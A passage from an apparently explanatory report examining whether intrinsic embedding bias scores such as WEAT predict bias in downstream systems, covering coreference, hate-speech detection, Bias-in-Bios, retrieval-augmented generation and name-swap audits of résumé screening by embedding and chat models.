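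They then built two kinds of system on each version. One kind was a coreference system, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. They tested these systems on WinoBias, a set of sentences about 40 occupations, such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Here "he" refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype. If "she" replaces "he", the right answer stays the same, but a biased system is more likely to choose the secretary.

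The other kind of system detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured its bias as the difference in precision and recall between tweets aimed at different groups, such as men and women. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hate speech, and recall is the share of hate speech tweets that the system flags.

Systems whose embeddings had higher WEAT scores were not consistently more biased across settings. The only clear positive correlation was in coreference with word2vec, and it was moderate. There was none with fastText. fastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so "childish" shares some of its vector with "child", and it is harder to change one word without affecting others. Modern encoders also split words into pieces, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expect them to be at least as unpredictable.

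For English hate speech, there was no overall correlation, but the results depended on how the researchers changed the bias. A lower WEAT score was associated with a smaller gap in recall when they used Attract-Repel, but with a larger gap when they used dataset balancing. A company therefore couldn't tell from a lower WEAT score alone whether its system had become fairer.

The Spanish results showed no positive correlation between embedding bias scores and system behavior for gender, and none for bias against migrants except in one narrow setting, which may be noise. The Spanish test first had to be rebuilt because the existing version was a literal translation of the English one. Nearly all its nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender have similar vectors regardless of what people think about women and science.

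### Matching the test words to the task

An obvious weakness of these results is that they compare measures of different stereotypes. One of the WEAT tests measures whether the vectors link men with mathematics and women with the arts, while WinoBias covers stereotypes about occupations such as physician and secretary. An embedding could have one of these gender stereotypes without the other.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiment with test words taken from the benchmarks. For coreference, they ran WEAT on the occupations in WinoBias and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words that were unusually common in hateful tweets, or in tweets about each group. They made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and computed rank correlations, which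 are 1 when two measures put the embeddings in the same order. The ranges below cover several ways of scoring each system.

| System and embedding method | WEAT with the benchmark's words | WEAT with its standard words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| Coreference, fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech by gender, word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
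| Hate speech by gender, fastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

For coreference, changing the choice of words turned no correlation into a very strong one, even with fastText. But the two columns also differ in which vectors were altered, because Katô and Miyao used the benchmark's words, along with their nearest neighbours, to change the bias as well as to measure it. In the first column, they changed the vectors for "physician" and "secretary" directly, so both the score and the system could be expected to change. In the second, they changed the vectors for words such as "algebra" and "poetry", which may have done little to the vectors for jobs. The strong correlation is therefore a best case, and it doesn't show how well WEAT would rank embeddings that differ for other reasons, such as their training text.

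Matching the words didn't help with hate speech. Correlations for racial bias were also weak, between −0.23 and 0.24. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word alone doesn't make a tweet hate speech. The system has to use the whole tweet, whereas WEAT compares isolated words. WinoBias is much more similar to WEAT, because a system whose embeddings place "he" closer to "physician" than to "secretary" can use that directly to pick an answer.

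Even when the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system did better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 in F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1). A company that adjusted its embeddings until WEAT reached zero would therefore still have a biased system. Some of the remaining bias could come from the separate collection of annotated text that the system also learns from.

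### Bias-in-Bios and the choice of test data

WinoBias sentences are puzzles written for researchers. The Bias-in-Bios task, which Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced in 2019, is closer to a decision about a person. A classifier predicts people's occupations from their biographies. Researchers usually measure bias as the difference between women's and men's true positive rates. The rate for women is the share of women in an occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies, and the rate for men is calculated the same way. If it identifies 60 of 100 female surgeons and 78 of 100 male surgeons, the gap is 18 percentage points. A recruiter using this classifier to find surgeons would miss more of the women than of the men.

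The result can depend heavily on who is in the test set. More than 90% of the nurses in Bias-in-Bios are women. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained one classifier and tested it on both the original data and a version with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. On the original data, the classifier's precision tended to be higher for women in occupations with more women, with a correlation of 0.71. On the balanced data, the correlation was −0.89.

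Balancing the test set can reverse the sign of the gap in precision between women and men, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, and mislabels as nurses 1% of the women and 0.2% of the men who aren't. The test set has 900 female nurses, 100 male nurses and 10,000 other people of each gender. The classifier labels 910 women as nurses, 810 of them correctly, so its precision for women is 89%. For men it is 70 out of 90, or 78%. If the researchers drop 800 female nurses to match the number of male nurses, the classifier labels only 190 women as nurses, 90 of them correctly. Its precision falls to 47% for women and stays at 78% for men, although the classifier hasn't changed.

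The true positive rates in this example don't change, and the correlation for them in the real data barely changed (0.78 on the original data and 0.75 on the balanced data). So researchers have to choose a measure of a system's bias before they can ask whether an embedding score predicts it, and some choices could reverse the answer.

Orgad and Belinkov also tested how much it matters which texts an intrinsic measure is computed on. They studied occupation classifiers trained on different versions of Bias-in-Bios, some balanced and some without words such as "he" and "she". Their intrinsic measure, used in place of WEAT, was how easily a second model could extract gender from a classifier's internal vectors. They compared this with the classifiers' bias. The measure explained 57% of the variation in bias (r² = 0.567) when computed on biographies, but 2.5% (r² = 0.025) when computed on WinoBias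 sentences.

This result supports Katô and Miyao's point with a newer network and a different measure. It is less useful for choosing an encoder, because Orgad and Belinkov measured the classifiers after training them for the task. By then, a company could directly count how many women and men its classifier recognizes.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) compared several intrinsic measures with the results of five language models on Bias-in-Bios. Tan and Celis's word-vector version of the association test correlated strongly with the models' bias, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. Five models are too few to support a firm conclusion, since with five a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

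Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of professions and scored each set for bias with different sentence templates. Templates that measure the same bias should rank the sets similarly. But scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, had a slightly negative correlation when the researchers used BERT's opening-marker vector. Scores agreed better when they used the vector of the inserted word. A bias score that depends this much on the template can't reliably predict what a system does.

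### Associations and decisions in current language models

Most of this evidence comes from fixed word vectors or models of BERT's generation. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that coreference resolution and toxicity detection also differ a lot from the decisions people now hand to large language models.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight sentence-embedding models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Each model first divided 100 probability points among universities or schools of different status, given only a surname. It also scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant's evidence stayed the same while the name changed.

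Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, the largest difference among the eight models, but its scores for applicants hardly changed with the surname. In five of the models, including Gemini, the surname's effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, but it was the only model whose decisions showed a statistically detectable preference for elite names, and that preference was also small.

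Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% range is about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong relationship remains possible. Almost all the decision effects were also close to zero, which left little for the associations to predict. The individual results are better evidence than the correlation, because they show that a model can have a very strong association with a name and still score two otherwise identical applications alike.

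The same result should not be expected from an embedding model. A chat model can work from the evidence in an application and ignore the surname, and the prompts in this test supplied plenty of evidence. Ranking by cosine similarity has no step for ignoring the surname, so whatever the surname adds to the vector goes into the score.

### Changing the embedder in a retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an embedding model finds documents similar to a user's question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) changed the embedding model's bias and measured the effect on the answers.

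They used questions that a man or a woman could correctly answer, such as one asking for a famous athlete. For any set of documents or answers, the bias is:

b = (number about women − number about men) / total number

If an embedder retrieves 35 documents about women, 60 about men and 5 about neither, the bias score b is −0.25. A score of −1 means all the documents are about men, and 1 means all are about women. Kim and colleagues used the same formula for political questions, replacing women with conservative views and men with liberal views. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the documents. It agreed with people's judgements of political leaning 60% of the time, while people agreed with each other 64% of the time.

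Kim and colleagues used contrastive fine-tuning to make 120 versions of GTE-base, a small embedding model with 109 million parameters. They made 60 versions for each topic. For the gender versions, they treated documents about women as matches for a question and documents about men as non-matches, so longer training made the embedder favour documents about women more strongly. They connected 20 versions for each topic to each of six language models, making 240 systems that each retrieved one document per question.

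In all six language models, the answers' bias rose roughly in a straight line with the embedder's:

R = s · E + L + ε

R is the bias of the whole system's answers, E the bias of the retrieved documents and L the bias of the language model when it answers without a document. The slope s is how much R changes for each unit change in E. The term ε covers everything else that affects R, such as irrelevant or badly written documents.

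Two results for Llama 8B give a rough value for the slope s. With the ordinary embedder, E was −0.25 and R was −0.62. With E at 0.38, R was zero. R therefore rose by 0.62 while E rose by 0.63, so s is about 0.98. If, for every 100 questions, the embedder replaced five documents about men with five about women, E would rise by 0.10, R would rise by about the same amount, and about five more answers would name a woman instead of a man.

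The table gives some of the other results. The slopes are equally rough, because each comes from only two points.

| Topic and language model | Language model alone | With the ordinary embedder | Embedder bias that gives balanced answers | Approximate slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Llama 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Gender, Llama 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Politics, Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
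| Politics, Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Politics, Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Politics, Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |

An embedder with 109 million parameters could cancel the bias of a language model with 405 billion, which is the clearest evidence that an embedder's bias can change what a system produces. But E is a very different measure from WEAT. It counts the documents that the embedder retrieves from the system's collection for the test questions, and it has the same units as the bias in the answers, so it is closer to a selection rate than to an association test.

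### Why a neutral embedder didn't give neutral answers

To get balanced answers, most of the systems needed an embedder that favoured the other side. The formula explains why. If R is zero, then:

E = −(L + ε) / s

For Llama 8B on gender, L + ε was about −0.37, so an embedder with no bias would still have produced answers that leaned towards men. The slope was 0.98, so cancelling this lean took an embedder bias of 0.37 / 0.98, or about 0.38. Gemma 27B on politics was the only exception in the table. It had almost no lean of its own, and its slope was so low that the embedder's bias had little effect on its answers.

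When the slope is low and the language model is strongly biased, no embedder can balance the answers. For example, if L + ε were −0.6 and the slope were 0.3, E would have to be 2, but it can't exceed 1. Kim and colleagues found one such case, Qwen 2 7B on politics.

The political results also show that ε can be large. Llama 405B had a bias of −0.81 without a document. With a neutral embedder its bias would have been about −0.04, so ε was about 0.77. Kim and colleagues attribute such differences to conflicts between the document and what the model already knows. Their instructions may have contributed, because in the political prompt they told the model to choose an answer based on the document whenever there was one. The language model's own bias therefore predicts the system's bias poorly, even though the slope is useful.

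In these systems, an embedder tuned to favour women produced fairer answers than a neutral one, with little loss in general search performance. It would score badly on an association test, so anyone choosing the embedder with bias closest to zero would have rejected it. The right amount of bias also depends on the language model, so a company that changed its language model would have to measure it again.

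Real systems usually retrieve several documents. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) extended the formula by giving each position in the list of results its own slope:

R ≈ s₁E₁ + s₂E₂ + … + sₖEₖ + c

Here k is the number of documents and c is a constant. The researchers controlled which group each position's document came from, instead of retraining the embedder, and then fitted the slopes for four language models. The formula predicted the bias of new arrangements in 17 of 24 settings. Each position had less influence as k grew. Some positions had negative slopes, so more documents about women in those positions went with more answers naming men.

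Zhao and colleagues also warn that this kind of score counts a refusal as neutral. A system that refused every question would have a bias score of zero but be useless. The same problem could arise in hiring if software gave no score to applications it could not easily compare.

### Whether retrieval raises or lowers social bias

Researchers have also compared language models with and without retrieval, with opposite results. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, report that retrieval often amplifies bias. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, report that retrieval usually reduces bias.

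Zhang and colleagues used questions that the available information can't answer. For example, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The unbiased answer is "unknown". Their score is the percentage of answers that follow the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. Their documents were single sentences from bias benchmarks, which they could classify as stereotyped or anti-stereotyped.

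GPT-3.5's gender bias score was 5.2 without retrieval, 14.5 with stereotyped documents and 4.5 with anti-stereotyped ones. The instruction-tuned Qwen 72B's score rose from −0.5 without retrieval to 12.2 with stereotyped documents, so a model that seems fair by itself can still repeat stereotypes from the documents it retrieves. The documents had much less effect when the question came with enough information to answer it.

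Parihar and Cheng retrieved ordinary passages of about 250 words from Wikipedia and C4. On a combination of StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, Llama 3 8B's overall bias score fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with C4. It fell for nine of ten types of bias and rose for socioeconomic status. On the same test, Mistral 7B's bias score rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with C4. When Llama had to reason step by step before answering, retrieval raised its bias score from 2.77 to 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with C4.

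The two sets of results are mostly compatible, because the tests used very different documents. A sentence written to express a stereotype should make a stereotyped answer more likely, while an encyclopedia article may give the model better information to base its answer on. Parihar and Cheng fairly object that short sentences are unlike the documents in real systems, but a company's own files could contain stereotypes that Wikipedia's editors would remove.

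Some of the reduction in Llama's bias could also reflect less confident predictions rather than less bias. For each sentence, their measure takes the log-probability of the stereotyped word minus that of the alternative, and counts zero if the alternative is more probable. Suppose a model favours the stereotype by 3 in one sentence and the alternative by 3 in another. Its average score is 1.5, even though it has no overall preference. If retrieval made the model's predictions less confident and both margins shrank to 2, the score would fall to 1.

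Zhang and colleagues compared three retrieval methods on the mixed collection, though neither study measured the embedder's bias and changed it, as Kim and colleagues did. BM25, which matches words and uses no embeddings, retrieved the smallest share of stereotyped documents, 46%. An embedding method called Contriever retrieved the largest, 59%. Yet GPT-3.5's bias was higher with BM25 (17.4) than with Contriever (9.8). This may be because BM25 found sentences that shared more words with the question. In the example above, one stereotype about secretaries would matter more than several about drivers, but a count of all stereotyped documents treats them the same. Kim and colleagues counted documents about men and women, which is much closer to what they measured in the answers.

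### When a score predicts behaviour

Scores predicted behaviour best when they used the same words or texts as the system and measured something the system relied on directly. WEAT on WinoBias's occupations met both conditions, as did the count of retrieved documents about men and women. WEAT on words from hateful tweets met only the first, because a tweet's meaning depends on much more than those words. Sivakumar and colleagues argue that many earlier studies couldn't distinguish a real lack of transfer from a mismatch between two metrics. Their own correlations were very high because they used one metric throughout.

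Even a well-matched score predicts changes in a system's bias better than it predicts the amount of bias. In both the coreference and the retrieval experiments, when the embeddings were less biased in one direction, so was the system's output, but zero bias in either didn't mean zero bias in the other. Labels, documents and other models all add their own bias. A score can therefore help a company adjust the encoder in a system it already has and can test, but it gives much weaker grounds for calling an encoder safe before anyone has decided how to use it.

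For software that ranks résumés by cosine similarity, a bias score suited to the task would use real job descriptions and whole résumés, and would measure how much the cosine changes when only the name changes. Computing that score takes almost the same work as running the software on those résumés and checking who makes the shortlist. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues similarly argue that testing a finished system may take no more effort than searching for the particular combination of word lists, embeddings and task in which WEAT happens to work.

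## Whether embedding models rank identical résumés differently by name

A test that changes only the name on whole résumés is a correspondence experiment, a method economists use to detect employer discrimination. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarizes the two best-known examples. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

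*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) uses three embedding models in place of the employer. All three are built on Mistral-7B, a language model trained only to predict the next word. E5-Mistral and GritLM are versions of Mistral-7B with contrastive fine-tuning, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral is E5-Mistral with more of it, so the three are closely related.

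### How the experiment worked

Wilson and Caliskan collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public datasets, in nine occupations ranging from chief executives to secondary school teachers. They put a first name and the surname Williams at the top of each résumé. Roughly equal numbers of Black and White Americans have that surname. The main tests used 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Another 40, all White names, were for a separate test of name frequency.

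The researchers cut off each résumé at 1,300 tokens, which kept most of the text because the average length was 1,154. They computed its cosine similarity with each job description ten times, wording the instruction to the model differently each time, and averaged the results. Pairing résumés with job descriptions within each occupation gives 39,814 pairs, so testing 80 names takes about 3.2 million comparisons per model.

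For each job description, the researchers selected the 10% of named résumés with the highest scores. Every résumé appeared with every name, so an unbiased model should have selected each group equally often. A chi-square test checked whether the split was further from equal than chance would explain. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

### Which names the models favoured

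The table shows the share of tests in which the models selected one group significantly more often than the other.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names, Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's names, women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men, White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women, Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
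| Black women, Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men, Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These are percentages of tests, not of applicants. Wilson and Caliskan write in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, their 2025 summary for the Brookings Institution, that Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time" compared with White men's. This means that Black men's names were selected less often than White men's in all 27 tests, but they could still have received 49% of the places, or 5%.

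The pattern doesn't look like the occupational stereotypes that association tests measure. GritLM favoured women's names for engineering jobs, although only 15% of the engineers in that category are women. Only E5-Mistral ever favoured Black names, and it did so for teaching and a general category of managers, neither of which has the highest share of Black workers. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat White and male as a default across all jobs. An employer who checked the encoder for a link between men and engineering would not have been testing for this default.

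The gender results are also hard to reconcile. White women's names were favored in 7 tests and White men's in 5, while Black women's names were favored in 18 and Black men's in 4. Yet when Wilson and Caliskan combined the races, men's names were favored in 14 tests and women's in only 3. Each comparison takes the top 10% of a different pool, so the cut-off changes, which may explain part of the mismatch. The mismatch still makes the overall preference for men less convincing than the result for Black men.

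### Why some percentages don't fit 27 tests

Most of the percentages in the table correspond to a whole number of tests out of 27. For example, 51.9% is 14 tests. But 8.6% would be 2.3 tests and 6.3% would be 1.7, and neither the paper nor the 2025 summary explains these fractions.

The figures for race most likely combine three selection cut-offs, which would make 81 tests. White names would then have been favoured in 69 (85.19%) and Black names in 7 (8.64%), with no difference in the other 5 (6.17%). Wilson and Caliskan seem to drop extra decimals and get the last percentage by subtraction, which would explain why they report 6.3% (100 − 85.1 − 8.6) instead of 6.2%. They report another result the same way, giving 17, 9 and 1 tests out of 27 as 62.9%, 33.3% and 3.8%. They also write that Black names were favoured only in E5-Mistral "at any threshold", which implies more than one threshold.

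They name only two occupations in which Black names were favoured, and two occupations at three cut-offs in one model make six tests, not seven. A third occupation may have favoured Black names at a cut-off other than 10%. The headline figure barely depends on this discrepancy, because 23 tests out of 27 is also 85.19%.

### How small a difference can win a test

A test win requires only a statistically significant difference, which can be tiny in a large sample. The 20 teacher résumés, each paired with 80 names, made 1,600 versions, and every shortlist had 160 places. On a single shortlist, White names would need to fill at least 93 of the 160 places (58%) for a significant result. A test that combines the shortlists for all 52 teaching jobs covers 8,320 places, and White names would need to fill only about 51.1% of them.

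The chi-square test also assumes that all 8,320 places are independent, although they come from only 20 résumés and 80 names. If "Hope" happens to suit the wording of teaching advertisements, résumés with that name could make many shortlists, and each place would count as new evidence that the model favours White people. Yadav's first analysis had the same kind of error with pairs of biographies. A safer test would give each name one average score and compare the 40 White names with the 40 Black ones.

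Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, ran a similar test on four other embedding models. They found a significantly uneven mix of groups in the shortlists for 3.66% of individual job posts. When they combined the shortlists for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.68%. They attribute the rise mainly to the sensitivity of the test.

Small differences in score can still have large effects when résumés have similar scores. Wilson and Caliskan found that a résumé from the right occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than one from a different occupation. A name that moved the score by 0.01 would have almost a quarter of the effect of being in the right occupation. How large a gap of 0.0437 is depends on the model, and it is large in one that gives nearly all texts similar cosines. The shortlists compared résumés within one occupation, where the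 gaps may be even smaller.

Suppose the second-best teaching résumé scores 0.700 with a Black name and the third-best scores 0.698, and a White name adds 0.003 to either. All 80 versions of the best résumé make the 160-place shortlist. The White versions of the second- and third-best résumés score 0.703 and 0.701, so they take all the remaining places, and White names end up with 120 places in total. If the third-best résumé had scored 0.690 instead, the split would have been 80 to 80 with the same name effect. The size of the bias in the shortlist therefore depends on how closely matched the résumés are, as well as on the model.

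### What happened when the names were equally common

In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in web text as the Black men's names. Wilson and Caliskan chose this ratio because it roughly matches the ratio of Americans who identify as White to those who identify as Black. They estimated the names' frequency from DOLMA, a public collection of 3.1 trillion tokens, because Mistral's training data is secret.

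A repeat of the race test used 40 White names that were about as common as the Black men's names, and the result reversed. Black names did significantly better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%, with no significant difference in the rest. Since the models, résumés and Black names were the same, the original result can't have come from a fixed preference for White names.

The headline result can be read as an artefact of name frequency. The models may represent common names better and rank them higher, so a White applicant with a rare name, such as Aileen, would do just as badly. The result can also be read as an example of how under-representation causes harm. If Black applicants tend to have names that are rarer in the training text, a model that ranks rare names lower will also tend to rank Black applicants lower. An applicant named Latoya would still be harmed, even if Aileen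 were too.

Both readings depend on rare names ranking lower. The name lists in the paper's appendix can help check this because they include each name's count in DOLMA. The table shows the midpoint of these counts for each group.

| Names | Median count in DOLMA |
|---|---|
| White men, main tests | 10.1 million |
| White women, main tests | 10.1 million |
| White men, matched test | 1.8 million |
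| White women, matched test | 1.8 million |
| Black men | 1.8 million |
| Black women | 0.5 million |

Replacing common White names with rarer ones turned a large advantage into a disadvantage, which is good evidence for a frequency effect. But frequency doesn't explain the other comparisons. Black women's names are less than a third as common as Black men's, but they were favored in 18 tests and the men's in only 4. White women's names are about 20 times as common as Black women's, while White men's are only 5.5 times as common as Black men's, yet the White advantage was much larger among men. Frequency alone would also predict roughly even results for equally common names, but Black names were favored, even though the Black women's names were still rarer than the White names they were compared with.

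For the matched set, Wilson and Caliskan had to use rarer White names than the original ones. Many of these are old-fashioned (Ethel, Mildred, Elmer, Wilbert) or sound like a child's (Timmy, Donny, Scotty), and the models may have ranked them lower for either reason. The name counts are also unreliable because they include other uses of the same word. "May" is the most common name on the list, with a count of 281 million, presumably because it is also a month. "Grant" and "Kenya" have the same problem.

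Another difficulty with the second reading is that how common a name is depends on how many different names a group uses, as well as on the group's share of the population. Wilson and Caliskan also deliberately chose distinctive names, while many Black applicants have names that are common among all Americans. The 5.5 ratio may therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of a typical Black applicant, even if it is realistic for someone with a distinctive name such as Tyrone.

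How common a name is probably affects the ranking, but something else about the names does too. A better test would compare common and rare names within each race, using names of similar age and formality. It should also repeat the comparison of White and Black men, since Wilson and Caliskan tried the matched names only with men and women combined, and it is unknown whether their strongest result would hold.

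If a model ranks a qualified applicant lower because of a rare name, the applicant can lose an interview even if the model hasn't learned a racial stereotype.

### Shorter résumés

Wilson and Caliskan also tested résumés reduced to a name and a job title, since a name should matter more in a short text. The gaps in selection rates grew, and the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%.

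Shortening the résumés also shifted results towards women's and Black names, so it did more than amplify an existing preference. The whole increase for gender came from tests that favoured women's names, which rose from 11.1% to 33.3%, while those favouring men's names stayed at 51.9%. For race, tests favouring Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%, and those favouring White names fell from 85.1% to 62.9%. The same name can help in one text and hurt in another, perhaps because the encoder's layers combine it with different words. An audit that used short profiles could therefore be wrong about full résumés.

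### Tests of other embedding models

Few researchers have repeated this experiment on newer embedding models. Seshadri and colleagues came closest, testing four commercial models: Mistral's mistral-embed, Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, and the small and large versions of OpenAI's text-embedding-3. They used 525 résumés written by a language model, 1,175 public résumés and 154 job posts, with 100 first names for each of the same four groups.

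The favoured group differed between models, so not all embedding models favour White men. With Cohere's model, White women were the largest group in the top 10% of résumés 48% of the time, and Black men 4% of the time. With mistral-embed, White men were the largest group 73% of the time, and White women 5%.

Seshadri and colleagues also introduced a more direct measure, which they call exclusion. They took the top résumés for a job, changed the names to ones associated with another race or gender, and counted how many résumés dropped out of the top group. On average, 46% of the top five dropped out. Even in the top 100, more than 12% dropped out with every model.

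A résumé that reached the top five partly because its name happened to suit the job will tend to fall after any change of name, so its fall after a swap between groups may not reflect severe discrimination. Seshadri and colleagues checked this by swapping names within a group, such as one White woman's name for another of similar frequency. These swaps pushed out nearly as many résumés as swaps between groups. Formatting also had a large effect, with mistral-embed dropping 73% of its top five when they replaced line breaks with spaces.

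Much of the instability is therefore arbitrary rather than racial or sexist, but some of it favors one group over another. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed 63% of the top-five résumés out of the top five, while the opposite change pushed out only 28%. Random sensitivity to names should affect both about equally. The other three models showed the opposite gender pattern, and they were more likely to drop a résumé when a Black name replaced a White one than the reverse.

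A company's own audit was more reassuring. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a ranking system built on a fine-tuned version of Google's EmbeddingGemma. They used language models to write 100 résumés for five jobs, then made nine versions of each with different combinations of sex, age, home location, languages and disability. Some versions had North African names instead of French ones. Changes in scores and shortlist membership were within the audit's tolerance for every version, although some measures of ranking stability and quality were borderline.

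The audit is weak evidence about the effect of names. Before computing any embeddings, the system used a language model to reduce each résumé to fields such as role, skills and education. None of those fields is for a name, so names may rarely have reached the encoder. The audit also ranked each version only against others of the same version, so if North African names had lowered every score in their version by 0.02, the ranks would not have changed. The separate check on scores could detect such a drop only if it exceeded the tolerance. Still, extracting the relevant facts first is a plausible way to make names matter less.

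Fine-tuning on hiring data can add to the problem. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a system that matches résumés to jobs using encoders such as E5. Putting gender back into its anonymized training résumés widened the gender gap in its rankings by about 10%, or 6% with an improved training method. The paper attributes this mainly to the data, in which 72% of the résumés came from men. Because the experiment changed the training data, not just the name on a finished résumé, it suggests that training data matter alongside the encoder.

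None of these tests covers the leading embedding models of 2026, such as Gemini Embedding 2 and the Nemotron family. But OpenAI still sells text-embedding-3-large, so Seshadri and colleagues' results apply to at least one current product.

### Chat models asked to judge résumés

In June 2026, Gao, Jiang and Yan published an audit of 14 chat models released between 2023 and 2026. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone call. To test for racial bias, they had each model judge 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, for about 6,000 real job postings.

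GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White and male applicants. Of 24,024 pairs, it called back only the White applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Its gap in favour of men was 1.92 points.

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of those results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The other four models showed no significant difference. The audit had gender results for 12 of the later models, of which ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or gender.

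Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that the models' behaviour changed because of post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers teach a model how to respond, including how to avoid discriminatory answers. The explanation is plausible, but the audit didn't test it, and its evidence about older models comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo.

Other audits show less uniform progress. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small open models, varying the wording of the job advertisement and the applicant's gender or race. They stated gender or race outright, which is a much stronger signal than a name. Words such as "competitive" and "dominant" lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of applicants who weren't White. They also cite an audit of over 360,000 résumés in which leading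 chat models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women, a difference that a test of race alone could miss.

A model can also appear unbiased because it can't assess candidates. One that gave everyone the same score would treat all groups equally but wouldn't help an employer choose. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms and found that several of the apparently less biased ones couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Wilson and Caliskan partly guarded against this problem by checking that résumés scored higher for jobs in their own occupation, but this doesn't show that the models could pick the better of two accountants.

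### Why the chat results don't apply to embedding models

If post-training is what stopped chat models from favouring White men, there is no reason to expect the same of embedding models that never went through it. E5-Mistral and GritLM started from the base version of Mistral-7B, which had not been trained to answer people. Contrastive fine-tuning then taught them which texts belong together. The contrastive loss does not reward a model for scoring two résumés the same when only the names differ.

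The tasks also differ. A chat model can disregard a name, as several did with Chilean surnames, but cosine similarity can't. Yes-or-no answers also hide small effects, because a name changes the answer only when the decision is close. GPT-3.5-turbo was biased, yet it gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In a ranking, any difference between two scores puts one résumé above the other.

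The sizes of the two effects can't be compared either, because the 2.12 points for GPT-3.5-turbo are a difference in callback rates, while Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% is the share of tests that favored White names. An embedding model could favor White names in every test and still have a smaller gap in selection rates than GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in callback rates.

A company that uses both an embedding model and a chat model would need to test both, because a fair chat model can't restore an applicant whom the embedding model has already left out.

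### What a name swap leaves out

Name-swap experiments are good at showing that a name caused a change in score, but they are much less informative about who would get an interview at a real company.

Wilson and Caliskan tested every résumé with names from every group, but the men and women who apply for a real job have different résumés. They cite research in which women's résumés more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often used "repaired" and "competed". Those words could affect a model's rankings even if names didn't, which is one reason removing names might not be enough.

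Seshadri and colleagues added awards, clubs and volunteer work to résumés to fit each applicant's identity. For example, the same product manager mentored at Black Girls Code as "Latoya Williams" and at Girls Who Code as "Heather Williams". With these additions, changing a White applicant to a Black one increased exclusion by 16.4 percentage points more than changing the name alone did, while the opposite change increased it by only 2.9. However, a language model wrote the activities, and it may have made some versions more relevant to the job than others.

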